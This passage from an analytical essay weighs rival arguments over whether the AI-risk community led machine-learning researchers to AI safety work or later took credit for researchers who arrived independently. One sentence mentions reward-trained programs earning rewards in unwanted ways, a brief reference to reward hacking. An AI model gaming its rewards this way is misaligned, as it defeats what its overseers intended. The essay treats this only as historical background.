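The argument depends most on the causal premise, which has the least support. Machine learning might have arrived at the same research without help, because anyone who trains a program with rewards will eventually see it earn them in some unwanted way, and a company that sells a chatbot has to make it do as users ask. Defenders can reply that Christiano, Leike and Amodei worked on learning from human preferences five years before ChatGPT, when no product depended on it. Christiano had also been writing since 2014 about machines that act on an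 overseer's approval. Ng knew the mathematics but felt no urge to use it for safety, so concern seems to have led people to these problems more than skill did. This is good reason to think that the community made the work happen sooner, but not that nobody else would have done it by, say, 2020.

Critics object that engagement requires listening as well as recruiting, and that MIRI heard the advice but did not change course. Defenders can point to Open Philanthropy, which clearly listened when it made four of these researchers its advisers and let their low opinion of MIRI's work limit its 2016 grant to MIRI. But this example does not help defend MIRI itself, because Open Philanthropy was a separate organization whose head had been MIRI's best-known critic.

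### The argument that the researchers were outsiders

The opposing case also comes down to four premises:

1. Until 2015 the community had few people who knew machine learning, and its main research institute worked on logic.
2. The researchers who took up AI risk came to it without the community.
3. The community did not act on their advice.
4. It later counted them as its own.

Critics conclude that the researchers are no evidence of engagement, and that the community has been living on borrowed credit.

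The two sides nearly agree that the AI risk community had little expertise in machine learning. Few people anywhere expected so much from neural networks, but that does not excuse neglecting machine learning as a whole. The MIRI representative's 2021 admission suggests that MIRI's side no longer disputes most of this criticism.

The weakest part of the critics' case is the claim that the researchers came to AI risk independently. This is probably true of Russell, though FHI's writers helped him express the argument. It is false of Christiano and Steinhardt, who were both discussing hostile AI on LessWrong in 2010. Critics can answer that if those two were members all along, they aren't evidence that the community reached anybody outside it. This may well be correct, but it is a new argument, and it contradicts the original premise that they were outsiders.

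The charge that the AI risk community ignored advice fits MIRI's research closely. But MIRI did not speak for the whole community, and Open Philanthropy acted on its advisers' views. Critics may answer that they meant MIRI and LessWrong, the people who had been most confident about AI. In that case, their conclusion should cover only MIRI and LessWrong, not FHI or Open Philanthropy.

The dated statements only partly support the accusation that the community claimed people afterwards. MIRI said in 2013 and in March 2015 that Russell's views were close to its own, which was true, and it called him an adviser only once he had become one. Alexander thanked Russell and claimed nothing. His 2023 list does take credit for researchers' work, but several of the researchers behind its best entry had been members of the community for years, and by 2026 other members were trying to give the credit back.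 Critics can reply that the looser remarks had more influence than the careful ones. Soares used the word "momentum" and Alexander the phrase "from nothing" without naming anyone who was persuaded, so readers supply the names themselves. Fritz, the trader, had seen the problem from the donor's side, when MIRI gave him the names of famous people who worried about AI and he wanted to know which of them believed in MIRI.
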